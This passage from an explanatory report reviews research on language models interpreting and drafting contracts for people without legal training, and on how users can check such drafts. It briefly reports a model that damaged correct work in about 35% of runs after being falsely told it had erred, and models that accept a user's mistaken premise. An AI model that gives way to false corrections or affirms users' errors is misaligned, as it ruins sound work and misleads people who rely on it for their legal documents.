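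One of the cases they re-ran was *Ellington v. EMI Music* (2014), from New York's highest court. Under a 1961 contract, the family of the jazz composer Duke Ellington received half of the net revenue that his publisher collected from foreign publishers. Those foreign firms were independent and kept half of the income. EMI later took over the publisher and replaced the independent firms with foreign companies it owned, which also kept half. Ellington's grandson argued that EMI was paying itself before it paid the family. The contract bound the publisher and its "other affiliates", so the case depended partly on whether that phrase covered companies that became affiliates after 1961.

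The models read "other affiliates" as including later ones, which would have helped the grandson, but the court held that without explicit language about future affiliates, the term covered only those that existed when the parties signed. Posner and Saran write that the court overlooked the distinction, but the majority addressed it directly.

The models' reading is natural, and a dissenting judge also sided with the grandson. But someone who relied on that reading in 2013 to predict their contractual rights would have been wrong.

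Arbel and Hoffman, who do not claim that models are always right, argue that using them to read clauses only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, such as picking a convenient dictionary. A method whose answer changes with the wording of the question is easy to misuse, so stability matters. Jonathan Choi took five of their scenarios, had a model reword each one 2,000 times, and found that the answers varied considerably.

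### One question in nine wordings

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of this problem. It used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had read these scenarios and said whether the policy covered the loss or that they couldn't decide. Each scenario received about 30 answers.

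In one scenario, Belinda's home insurance covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". She is a sculptor and fills her bath with paint to dip her work in. The bath cracks, and the paint leaks through the floor and damages her walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that it did.

Purushothama and colleagues asked the models about each scenario in nine ways, keeping the facts and the policy the same. One version asked whether the policy covered the person, "yes or no", another changed this to "no or yes", and a third asked whether the policy did *not* cover them. Four more asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a positive or negative statement, and two offered multiple-choice answers in different orders.

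The researchers tested 15 models: eight versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two each of OLMo 2 and Gemma, one Ministral model, GPT-2 and GPT-4. Many had received little training after the initial stage of learning from text. The researchers chose such models because the study targeted Newsom's idea that a huge amount of text is enough to teach a model what ordinary people mean.

The results were poor:

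- Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question, and three more did so for over 92% of them.
- Across 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same answer in all nine wordings.
- Llama 3 70B's rate of "covered" answers shifted by more than 40 percentage points when the statement it had to agree with became negative.

The second result sounds worse than it is. Asking whether somebody disagrees that a person is not covered would confuse people too, and one different answer among the nine wordings is enough to break unanimity. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

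The models' answers agreed only moderately with people's, at best. GPT-4 did best on the plain question, where its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers. It would have matched the majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% figure assumes a cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" chosen to fit the human answers as closely as possible.

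A separate study, *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025), reached almost the same figure and drew a more hopeful conclusion. It compared models with laypeople, lawyers and judges on terms from real court cases. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Models predicted the public's reading about as well as, but no better than, judges who relied on dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation.

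The two studies disagree mainly about what standard a tool should meet. Purushothama and colleagues think a tool that is wrong about one time in six should not influence a judge, while Martínez compares the tool with the judges themselves. A designer checking a contract alone would realistically have no other check, so Martínez's comparison is closer to their situation, although they can't tell which of the tool's answers are wrong.

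### Newer models are steadier

Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-5, fewer wordings and new answers from people. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but still did not track people's judgments well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) similarly report in *Speaking of Language* that leading commercial models were less sensitive to rewording than small ones and agreed with people to some extent, but sometimes gave implausible answers.

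GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026. Those models are probably more consistent still. It is harder to guess whether they also agree more with ordinary readers, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 more clearly in consistency than in agreement.

Many contracts use reasonableness as a standard. The most recent comparison of models with people, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), put 25 difficult legal questions about reasonableness to both. The models' typical answers were usually within the range of human ones. The difference was statistically significant on 19 questions but extreme on only four. On one of those four, about the detention of immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings.

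The models also slightly favoured governments and corporations. Such a bias could matter to a freelancer who asks a model whether a large client's delay in paying was "reasonable".

### Three objections and their replies

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object to generative interpretation, the use of language models to interpret legal texts. They argue that models do not reliably repeat their answers, and that nobody has shown that the answers measure what people understand by a text. They think experiments cannot settle the second point because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning" (quoted by Arbel and Hoffman).

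Arbel and Hoffman wrote in 2024 that most contract cases offer no ground truth. Their hidden-clause experiment addresses this problem by having models predict a clause that the parties actually wrote, so each prediction can be checked against the original. Arbel and Hoffman also rewrote other terms of the contracts to shift bargaining power, and the models' predictions shifted accordingly, which suggests that the models were using the text and not just predicting the usual deal.

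This answers the objection better for missing terms than for vague ones. When two parties sign a contract that mentions "accepted work", there is no hidden sentence to settle whether a friendly email counts as acceptance. The closest thing to a right answer is a court's later decision or most people's reading, and those can differ.

Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert think corpus linguistics, which looks for patterns in a large, fixed collection of real texts, provides better evidence than language models do. Purushothama and colleagues summarise their complaint that a model's answers are harder to replicate, less transparent and less generalisable. Anyone can rerun a corpus search for "landscaping" and count how often it appears near "trampoline", whereas a chatbot's answer can't be traced to particular sentences in its training data.

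Waldon and colleagues, who criticize the use of models for interpretation, advise anyone who does use one to choose an open model, record its settings and try several prompts. This would make the result repeatable, though not fully explainable. Corpora involve choices too, since somebody selects the texts. Counting a word's uses also does not establish whether this policy covers this trampoline, so a person still has to decide. The comparison between models and corpora hardly matters for non-expert users, who are never going to search a corpus.

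Waldon and colleagues argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal term means. They reject four beliefs that make the practice attractive: that training data reflects natural language use, that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, that chatbots can generalise accurately about their own training data, and that they are less biased than dictionaries and other traditional tools. A model that answers a question about "landscaping" may be repeating what people have written about the word, such as dictionary entries, without drawing on how people use it. In the researchers' tests, very small changes to Judge Newsom's questions produced opposite answers.

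Their first three points give reasons a model might fail, but only a comparison with people can show whether it does. The comparisons so far show moderate success. Sensitivity to small changes in wording is a more serious problem in court, where a judge or a party can keep rewording the question until the answer suits them. Someone checking their own draft has nothing to gain from doing this, but a hopeful question such as "this protects my deposit, right?" could accidentally lead the model to the answer they want.

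Much of the experimental evidence on the critical side comes from one circle of researchers. Waldon and Schneider worked on both *Prompting from the bench* and the article on Newsom's questions, and Schneider also worked on the repeat with GPT-5. They do recommend using a model to produce arguments for and against each reading, which a person then judges.

### When competent readers disagree

A model that gives the same answer every time can still mislead if people disagree about what a term means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as what happens when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out or contest the meaning.

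Contracts contain both ambiguous and vague words. An ambiguous word has separate meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical or emotional harm. A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning but no clear boundary. Drafters often use vague terms deliberately, because "reasonable efforts" is easier to agree on than a list of duties.

People also often settle on one meaning, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently. Huge numbers of people ask the same few systems, so one choice of meaning spreads widely. Users tend to take a polished answer as final, though they might argue with a friend's opinion. Courts and officials who interpret a term usually give reasons and allow an appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick a meaning to be useful, and object only when the choice causes harm.

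Their paper is conceptual, but experiments offer some support. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* found that models' answers varied less than people's. In the earlier study that supplied the insurance scenarios, InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, overestimated how much readers agreed, although a few worked examples reduced the error. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, warn against replacing human annotators with reasoning models where disagreements matter. The reasoning that made GPT-5 steadier may therefore not make it better at noticing that readers disagree.

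How researchers score models can encourage or discourage the problem. *Prompting from the bench* allowed only the answers "covered" and "not covered". LegalBench uses the same kind of insurance scenarios but adds a third answer, "it's ambiguous", which is correct when the people who voted disagreed strongly (*Thomson*, 2026). A model has to recognise such disagreement to do well on that task.

The designer's contract contains both easy and hard wording. Clause (a), which assigns all rights "upon creation", is easy. A good model should conclude every time that the client owns the logo before paying the second $1,000, because the clause makes ownership depend only on the logo's existence. This is an entailment question, and the designer would learn from the answer that the contract departs from what they meant.

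Clause (b) requires a refund of fees for "unaccepted work", so its effect depends on what counts as accepted. Suppose the client looks at three sketches, writes "Love the second one, can we try it in green?" and gives notice a week later. Some readers would say the client accepted the second sketch, while others would say that a client who asks for changes hasn't accepted anything yet. If a model answers "Yes, the client accepted it, so you keep the fee", the designer may sign without learning that people disagree about this and that $1,000 depends on it.

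The designer could get a more useful answer by asking the model for the best argument on each side. If both arguments are plausible, the clause needs rewording, whichever side the model would choose. "The designer keeps the deposit if either side ends the contract" states what the designer wanted, and under that wording the deposit doesn't depend on acceptance.

### What readers understand and what a court would hold

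A language model could read a clause exactly as ordinary people do and still be wrong about its legal effect, because courts start from how a reasonable person would understand the words but also apply legal rules that such a person may not know.

In *Snell*, Newsom asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline was landscaping, but the court didn't need to decide that question. The landscaper lost because he had stated in his insurance application, which Alabama law made part of the policy, that his work did not include playground equipment. A model given only the word "landscaping" and the facts about the trampoline could have matched public opinion exactly and still got the outcome wrong.

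In *Ellington*, the court used a presumption about future affiliates to decide what the phrase meant. In the designer's case, a court could read "unaccepted work" in the client's favour under the rule that ambiguous terms are read against the drafter, even if 60% of ordinary readers preferred the designer's reading.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) separates three judgments that people draw on when assessing a transaction: what the words communicated, what is fair, and what a court would do. Laypeople distinguish among these, and tend to rate an agreement's enforceability higher than its fairness. A user who asks a model "Is this clause OK?" could be asking about any of the three.

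Models may also mispredict judges because they follow the law too closely. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied the precedent and a legally irrelevant factor, how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent less weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. One criminal appeal is weak evidence about contract disputes, but a judge might well feel some sympathy for a freelancer whose client took the logo and never paid.

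Ordinary meaning also cannot settle whether a clause is lawful. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether clauses in German employment contracts were legal, and found that accuracy fell as reasoning effort increased. So although reasoning made GPT-5 read insurance policies more consistently, it does not necessarily make the model better at judging what the law allows.

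The difference matters even for clause (a), whose wording is clear. A model that reads "upon creation" correctly will report that the client owns the logo as soon as it exists. But if the designer emailed the contract and started work, and neither side signed it, an American court would probably hold that the designer still owns the copyright, because a transfer needs a signed document. To answer correctly, the model needs the law and the facts as well as the clause, and the designer may not think to mention that nobody signed.

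## Why users without legal training cannot check a draft by reading it

Users who can't fully trust a model's reading of a draft can still read it themselves, and courts rely heavily on this safeguard. *From Process to Evidence* (James Bryan Williams, 2026) describes a rule that New York's court system adopted in March 2026. Where a judge applies it, everyone who files court papers, with or without a lawyer, must "carefully review" any text that AI helped to write, and their signature certifies that they did.

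Applied to any binding document, the reasoning behind the safeguard runs:

1. The user reads the whole draft before signing it.
2. A user who reads the draft understands what each clause does.
3. A user who understands the clauses notices every departure from what they meant.
4. A user who notices a departure gets it corrected.
5. So the signed document matches the user's intent.

Users must complete all four steps to correct a place where the draft departs from what they meant, so modest failure rates at each step compound. If they completed each step 80% of the time, they would correct only 41% of these departures.

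### Reading the draft

Most people don't read the terms businesses write for them. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and reported in 2014 that one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Most of those who opened it read only a small part.

The designer has better reasons to read than a shopper, who can't change a licence agreement. The designer asked for the logo contract and can have any clause rewritten. People therefore probably skip their own drafts less often than the shoppers skipped licence agreements.

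*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit about using AI in their own legal matters between January 2023 and January 2026, often to draft documents or letters. About 17% of them reported checking the output against another model, an authoritative source or a professional. In 30 of the discussions, the poster asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice while there was still time to act on their replies. Most posters reported neither kind of check, but some may have checked without mentioning it, so the share who acted without any check could be smaller.

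Fifteen posters compared several models, and one described making them "argue with each other". Comparing models can expose an invented statute. But a second model that hasn't been given the details of the designer's deal has no basis for flagging clause (b), the refund, because the clause is ordinary.

Posters reported good outcomes most often when their opponents also had no lawyer, and least often when they had one. The difference may be because opponents with lawyers had more money or better cases. Still, an opponent's lawyer may well be the first person with legal training to read the AI's text closely.

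### Understanding the sentences

Legal writing is hard to follow partly because of how lawyers structure sentences. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of written and spoken English, in a collection of about 10 million words. The contracts contained far more rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capitalization and center-embedded clauses, which are clauses placed in the middle of a sentence.

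A center-embedded version of clause (b) might read, "The Designer shall, upon termination of this Agreement, which either party may effect by giving two weeks' written notice, refund fees for unaccepted work." The reader has to remember "The Designer shall" for sixteen words before learning what the designer must do. Splitting the clause into two sentences avoids this: "Either party may end this agreement by giving two weeks' written notice. The Designer then refunds fees for unaccepted work."

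In two experiments with 184 people in total, readers remembered and understood less of contract extracts with these features than of versions without them. Center-embedding reduced recall the most. An earlier paper by the same group, *What did I sign?*, reports that people with less experience of written language understood less of a contract, but that legalese reduced their understanding no more than it reduced that of experienced readers.

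MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* gives the recall figures, including those from a later experiment with more than 100 lawyers:

| Readers | Recalled from legalese | Recalled from plain English |
|---|---|---|
| People without legal training | About 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | About 45% | Over 50% |

Lay readers of the plain version therefore remembered at least as much as lawyers did of the legalese. Recall matters less for the designer, who can reread the contract while checking it, than it did for these readers. But comparing clauses pages apart does depend on memory, and the landlord would have to do this to find the two conflicting clauses in the sister's lease.

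A user can ask a chatbot to draft in plain English. Lawyers in a follow-up experiment rated plain contracts just as enforceable as the originals, so the user would probably lose little. But some users may not want a plain contract. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 200 laypeople to write either laws against crimes or stories about the same crimes, and another 80 to write either laws or a tour guide's description of them. Both groups put clauses in the middle of sentences (center-embedding) more often when writing laws. The researchers think people write this way to signal authority, much as a magic spell uses strange words. If so, a user might think a convoluted draft is more official than a plain one.

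Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, doubts that the test extracts in the lawyers' experiments resemble real contracts. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, Adams calls the "legalese" extract in one published pair absurdly archaic. It uses the word "scienter", which appeared in 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, while "negligence" appeared in 3,742. Adams also complains that the extracts leave out phrases that cause disputes, such as "indemnify and hold harmless" and "consequential damages", but admits that the experiment could hardly have included them, because simplifying them might have changed their meaning.

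A clause in an AI draft can be easy to read and still have consequences the user misses. "The Designer shall indemnify the Client against all losses" has nine words and no interrupting clause, but a designer could follow its grammar perfectly and not realise that it might cost them many times their fee.

Readability scores also can't show whether a draft says what the user meant. *Research shows most online consumer contracts are incomprehensible but still legally binding*, an article in The Conversation, reports that popular websites' sign-up contracts require more than 14 years of education on average. The formulas behind that figure use only sentence length and the number of syllables per word. If a web shop owner's AI-drafted terms scored well, the owner would know that customers could get through the sentences, but not whether the terms did what the owner wanted.

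### Noticing what is wrong or missing

James Williams divides errors in AI-drafted court papers into errors of commission, where the text contains a mistake, and errors of omission, where something is missing. A reviewer can check a misquoted case against the original. But nothing in the text points to a missing argument or fact, so the reviewer can find it only by redoing the work the AI was supposed to do.

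Users can still check a draft for things they know they want. The dismissed employee who wants their job back can search the complaint for that request and see that it isn't there. But reading won't reveal an omission on a point the user never thought about. For instance, once the client owns all rights in the logo, the designer may need permission to show it in a portfolio. A designer whose clients have never objected to this is unlikely to notice that the contract doesn't give permission.

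People also struggle to work out what a contract implies about a point it leaves open. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment with hidden clauses, lay readers chose the right outcome 55% of the time on average. They were right 71.1% of the time for a contingency fee agreement, where a lawyer's pay depends on winning, but only 32.2% of the time for the contract between the rapper and the talent agency, which is not much better than guessing. Law students did only marginally better than lay readers overall.

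Much of a document's legal effect comes from law outside the text, so users cannot discover it by reading the draft, however carefully. For instance, a stepfather may be satisfied with the phrase "my children" in his draft will because he thinks it includes his stepchildren, but the law generally reads the phrase to exclude stepchildren he has not adopted.

Lay readers also tend to expect courts to enforce even terms they find unfair. *The Generative Reasonable Person* cites an experiment on hidden fees by Roseanna Sommers and Meirav Furth-Matzkin, in which lay people doubted that the customer had consented but still expected enforcement. People with elite legal training were more sceptical. A bakery owner in Los Angeles who makes the same assumption will think the ban on working for another bakery protects the business, although California law makes it void. The assumption can also hurt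 users after signing, because they may discover an unfair term and give up without asking whether it binds them.

Nobody seems to have tested directly how well people find such faults in documents that AI wrote for them. As of July 2026, James Williams knew of no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. The most useful experiment would have people describe a deal they want, give them a draft that departs from it in known ways, and count how many departures they notice. Until somebody runs one, estimates of how often people miss these faults must be inferred from the studies of reading and comprehension.

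### Getting the draft corrected

Suppose the designer does notice the indemnity and tells the AI to make it fair. The AI might reasonably make the clause mutual, so that the client also promises to cover the designer's losses. That looks fairer, but the designer's own promise still has no upper limit. The designer needed a cap, perhaps at the $2,000 fee, but could not have asked for one without knowing that such caps exist.

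*Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that writing good legal prompts takes both legal and technical skill, which users without legal training may not have. Technical skill matters less now that current models handle clumsy requests well, but legal skill is still needed when a user asks for a specific change. An open question works better, because a designer who asks, "What are the usual ways to limit this?" will probably learn about caps from the answer.

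A correction can also go wrong because the user is mistaken and the model agrees. GPT-5.6 Sol, as described earlier, damaged correct work in about 35% of runs after a false accusation of error. James Williams cites older research on a related tendency called contra-factual bias, in which a model accepts a false premise in a question.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025), a British study, gives an example of a model accepting a user's mistake. The user wrote that their father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". A lawyer presumed that the user meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained that section. GPT-4o repeated the garbled name and described what the section forbids. The model is two years old, and newer ones may well catch this mistake. But a user who writes, "Since I own the logo until I'm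 paid, please shorten clause (a)," is relying on the model to point out that the first half of the sentence is wrong.

### Confidence in legal text

People who feel sure of a draft have little reason to check it. Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 288 UK residents on how people without legal training react to AI-written legal advice. They collected two answers to each of 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, one from GPT-4o and one from a lawyer. In the first two experiments, each participant saw nine answers from each source and rated how confident they would feel acting on them, from 1 to 9.

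| Participants | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 50 people, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 1: 50 people, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2: 78 people, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

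In the third experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or a model had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have correctly identified which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was reliable (effect size 0.53), but people were still often wrong.

When participants were not told where the advice came from, they preferred the model's by half a point or less on a nine-point scale, even though people can tell the two sources apart slightly better than chance. For someone checking a draft, it may matter more that people rated both sources highly, at about 7 out of 9, with no way of knowing whether the advice was right. Schneiders and colleagues did not assess its accuracy either.

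The study does not establish why people preferred the model. The model's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but they scored as harder to read. One explanation in the study is that participants mistook complexity for quality, which would fit the finding that lay people write in a convoluted way when they want to sound official. The comparison also rests on only three lawyers, who wrote brief answers without pay and one of whom co-authored the study. Participants rated advice on somebody else's problem, so they may be more careful with a contract of their own.

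The model's advantage disappeared when participants were told the source. Lawyers seem to react more strongly to such labels. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024), 75 lawyers and law students judged the correctness and language of legal documents and clearly preferred those they believed a human had written. That suspicion might equally lead a professional to read an AI draft more closely or to reject a good one.

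### Whether warnings help

*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?*, a 2025 Princeton thesis, tested the effect of warning users that AI makes mistakes. It split more than 900 participants into five groups. Three saw a weak, medium or strong warning, one saw a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, and one saw nothing. Participants then read about a legal problem, said what they would do, asked a built-in chatbot for advice, and rated it.

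Neither the warnings nor the marketing claim changed people's trust significantly. The evidence that the stronger warnings had a modest effect was inconclusive. Before the experiment, 21% of participants had asked a chatbot for legal advice. The vast majority of them had found the advice credible and acted on it, so the warnings contradicted their own experience.

Warnings about a particular task sometimes work better than general ones. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students became significantly more likely to check summaries, but the maths warning had no significant effect, partly because some students already trusted AI's maths and partly because they were short of time.

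Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School tried stronger measures against what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people leave the thinking to AI. They paid participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had got it right. Both measures reduced people's reliance on faulty AI answers but did not end it.

People drafting contracts get no such feedback. The designer has money at stake, as the Wharton participants did, but no one says at signing whether clause (a) is right.

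### What the user knows and a lawyer doesn't

Experts also miss errors, including some that are much easier to find than a departure from what the user meant, so a user's lack of legal training is not a reason to leave the checking to them. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer for briefs full of inaccurate AI-generated citations. Scientific American reports that the lawyer, after learning that one precedent was invented, promised not to do it again and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

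Even a careful lawyer can't tell whether a draft says what the user meant without asking the user. The user is the only authority on what they wanted, and the lawyer knows what the words will do. Neither kind of knowledge can replace the other:

| Draft | A user reading alone | A lawyer reading alone |
|---|---|---|
| Designer assigns all rights "upon creation" | Can see that this isn't the deal | Sees a common clause |
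| Complaint asks only for lost wages | Can see that the job is missing | Sees a normal claim |
| Designer gives an uncapped indemnity | May not grasp the risk | Sees the risk, but not whether the designer would accept it |
| Will leaves the estate to "my children" | Sees their own words | Knows that the word normally leaves out stepchildren, but not that this man has any |
| Lease lets the sister leave at any time but also sets a minimum term | Can find the conflict by reading closely | Finds the conflict, but not which clause the landlord meant |

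Users without legal training can therefore catch the departures in the first two rows if they read the draft and understand its sentences. A designer who looked only for the answer to "When does the client own the logo?" would have a good chance of spotting clause (a). With the indemnity and the will, however, users have to learn something about the law before they can check the draft against their own wishes.

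A lawyer who interviews a client combines legal knowledge with the client's knowledge of what they want, and the interview is a large part of what the client pays for. A user who hires a lawyer only to review an AI draft should therefore send a list of the results they want with the draft. Without that list, the lawyer can check whether the contract is legally sound but not whether it does what the user wants.

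### What checking costs

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj describes a "verification-value paradox". According to James Williams's summary, the efficiency gained from AI increases the need to check its output by hand, and that checking often leaves almost no net benefit.

At $345 an hour, the average rate for a consumer lawyer, a one-hour review would take 17% of the designer's $2,000 fee. If the lawyer also needed an hour to learn about the deal, the bill would reach $690, and the designer might as well have asked the lawyer to write the contract.

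The paradox is weaker for non-expert users than for lawyers. A law firm that checks everything loses the time it hoped to save. Many people who draft with a chatbot would otherwise have written the contract themselves or had none, so even a partly checked draft may leave them better off. Reusing a contract also makes review more affordable. If the designer pays for one review and uses the contract with twenty clients, the $345 comes to about $17 per job. A will can't be reused this way because each person needs their own, and mistakes in it can involve property as valuable as a house.

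Better tools could also make checking faster. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students court complaints to analyse, some with AI-generated highlighting, some with a one-sentence AI summary, and some with both or neither. Highlighting alone cut the students' time by 30% without lowering the measured quality of their work. Summaries alone made no difference, and adding them to the highlighting reduced the time saved. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software. Law students are also more practised at reading complaints than most people who file one. The students worked faster but no more accurately. Similar highlighting might therefore persuade more users to check a draft, but it would not by itself help them recognise a bad clause.

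## Translating the draft back into plain language

Users who cannot judge a draft by reading it may be able to judge a plain account of what it does. In back-translation, a language model restates the draft in everyday words, and the user compares the restatement with what they meant. People have checked machine translations in a similar way for at least twenty years, and researchers now use the idea to check software specifications.

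### The method, step by step

1. An AI system drafts the document from the user's request.
2. A second model, or the same model in a new conversation, receives only the draft and restates in plain words what each clause does.
3. The user compares the restatement with what they want and marks anything wrong, missing or surprising.
4. The user describes each problem in their own words, and the system revises the draft.
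5. A model restates the revised draft, again without the request, and the user compares again. They stop when the user has nothing left to correct.

The new restatement should cover the whole document, because a model that changes one clause sometimes alters another.

For the designer's logo contract, the restatement might read like this:

| The draft | The restatement | What the designer can tell from it |
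|---|---|---|
| (a) The designer assigns all rights "upon creation" | "The client owns the logo as soon as you make it." | This isn't the deal |
| (b) On termination, the designer refunds fees for unaccepted work | "If either of you ends the contract, you pay back fees for any work the client hasn't accepted." | This isn't the deal, if "fees" includes the deposit |
| (c) The designer gives an uncapped indemnity | "You cover the client's losses if another company sues over the logo." | There is a promise the designer never asked for |

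The plain-language restatement reveals clause (a) immediately. It probably reveals clause (b) too, but would do so more reliably if it mentioned the $1,000 deposit.

The designer learns about the promise in clause (c) but not that it has no upper limit. The clause doesn't mention a limit, so a model that restates only the words on the page would leave this out. To point out the missing cap, it would have to compare the clause with similar promises, which often have one.

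A restatement can also be accurate but fail to reveal a misunderstanding. If a will leaves everything to "my children", the model may write "Your children share everything equally." A man who wants to include his two stepsons, and thinks "my children" covers them, will think the same of the restatement.

### Why the restating model should not get the request

If the designer asks for a summary in the same conversation that produced the contract, the model may restate the request, which is already in plain words, instead of the draft. It may answer, for example, that the client owns the logo once the client has paid in full. The designer would then be comparing the request with itself, and clause (a) would stay in the draft. Asking in a new conversation mostly avoids this, although some chatbots remember earlier conversations unless the user turns that feature off.

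Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, studied plain-language restatements of formal specifications, which are precise statements, in logic or code, of what a program must do. In their tool, one model restates a specification in English and another compares the restatement with the original request. When the restating model also saw the request, the tool caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications. They point out that a model told to ignore the request can fail to do so.

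A model that never sees the request can also fall back on what similar documents usually contain. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, found this in operator manuals for farm machinery. He or she planted 5,332 errors in manuals translated into 24 languages and had a small language model translate the faulty passages back into English. Some of the errors weakened "must" to "should" or "may", and the back-translation showed the weaker word 94% of the time. After the model was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, the figure fell to 30%.

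The trained model had learned that English manuals normally use "must", so it often wrote "must" where the translation had something weaker. For example, it turned an Estonian instruction that operators *should* collect used oil into one that they *must*. The model's scores for translation quality still rose, because its output looked more like the original manuals.

The model in this test was tiny by current standards, and general chatbots may be more faithful. But a legal tool trained heavily on standard contracts could plausibly make the same mistake, reporting the usual clause where the draft has an unusual one.

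### Two conditions for catching a departure

Translating a draft back into plain language catches a departure from what the user meant only if the restatement includes the departure and the user notices it. The chance of catching it is the chance that it is included, multiplied by the chance that the user notices it once it is included.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a plain-language restatement includes 80% of the draft's departures from what the designer meant, and the designer notices 60% of those. The designer then catches 48% of all the departures (0.8 × 0.6). A perfect restatement would raise that only to 60%, and a perfectly attentive designer only to 80%.

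Making a plain-language restatement more complete can make users less likely to read it closely. A restatement that covers every exception in a forty-page lease might take fifteen pages, and few landlords would read it all with care. They would read a one-page summary, but it would leave out most of the lease.

Omissions are probably harder for both the model and the user to catch. Suppose the dismissed employee wants lost wages and the job back, but the complaint asks only for lost wages. An accurate restatement is "You are asking the court for your lost wages." Withholding the employee's original request from the model stops it from repeating that request, but also stops it from reporting what the draft left out. The employee then has to notice a missing sentence, which is harder than spotting a wrong one.

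This is inferred from how the method works, not measured. Oksanen deliberately removed conditions from the manuals but did not interpret the back-translation results for these omissions, because the automatic scoring was unreliable on that type of error.

Users can improve their chances of noticing where the draft differs from what they meant by listing the results they want before they read the restatement, then checking it for each one. A list doesn't help with points they never thought about.

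### What machine-translation users caught and missed

People who send a message in a language they can't read are in much the same position as the designer. They know what they want to convey but can't judge whether the text conveys it.

The method has a well-known flaw, which Harold Somers described in 2005. A bad translation can still produce the exact original when it is translated back. Oksanen repeats one of Somers's examples, the idiom "tit for tat". A program can translate such a phrase word for word into nonsense, then translate the nonsense word for word into the original phrase. Somers also found almost no correlation between automatic quality scores for the outward translation and scores for the full round trip. Something similar happens with contracts when the restatement repeats a legal term. If the restatement still says "The designer indemnifies the client", the designer learns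 nothing about what the clause means.

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to write messages for web forms in Czech or Estonian using a translation program. The researchers switched back-translation and two other aids on and off. Users rated their confidence in each translation from 1 to 5, and native speakers rated its quality. Back-translation raised users' confidence by about 0.6 points but did not significantly change the quality. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14).

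The translations already averaged 4.19 out of 5, so back-translation had limited room to improve them. Another possible explanation is that users drifted from the intended message as they reworded it. When back-translation was the only aid, rewording brought the translation 0.33 points closer to what users had typed, but took what they had typed 0.24 points further from the message the researchers had asked them to send. Zouhar and colleagues suspect that the raters counted harmless rewording as a change of meaning. If the drift was real, though, people revising a contract could likewise end up with a draft that matches their latest instruction but not what they originally wanted.

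Back-translation looks more useful when people only have to accept or reject a text. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, showed 65 physicians 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions, each with a Chinese translation by Google Translate. The physicians, none of whom knew Chinese, decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a back-translation (35 physicians) or an automatic rating of the translation's quality (30 physicians).

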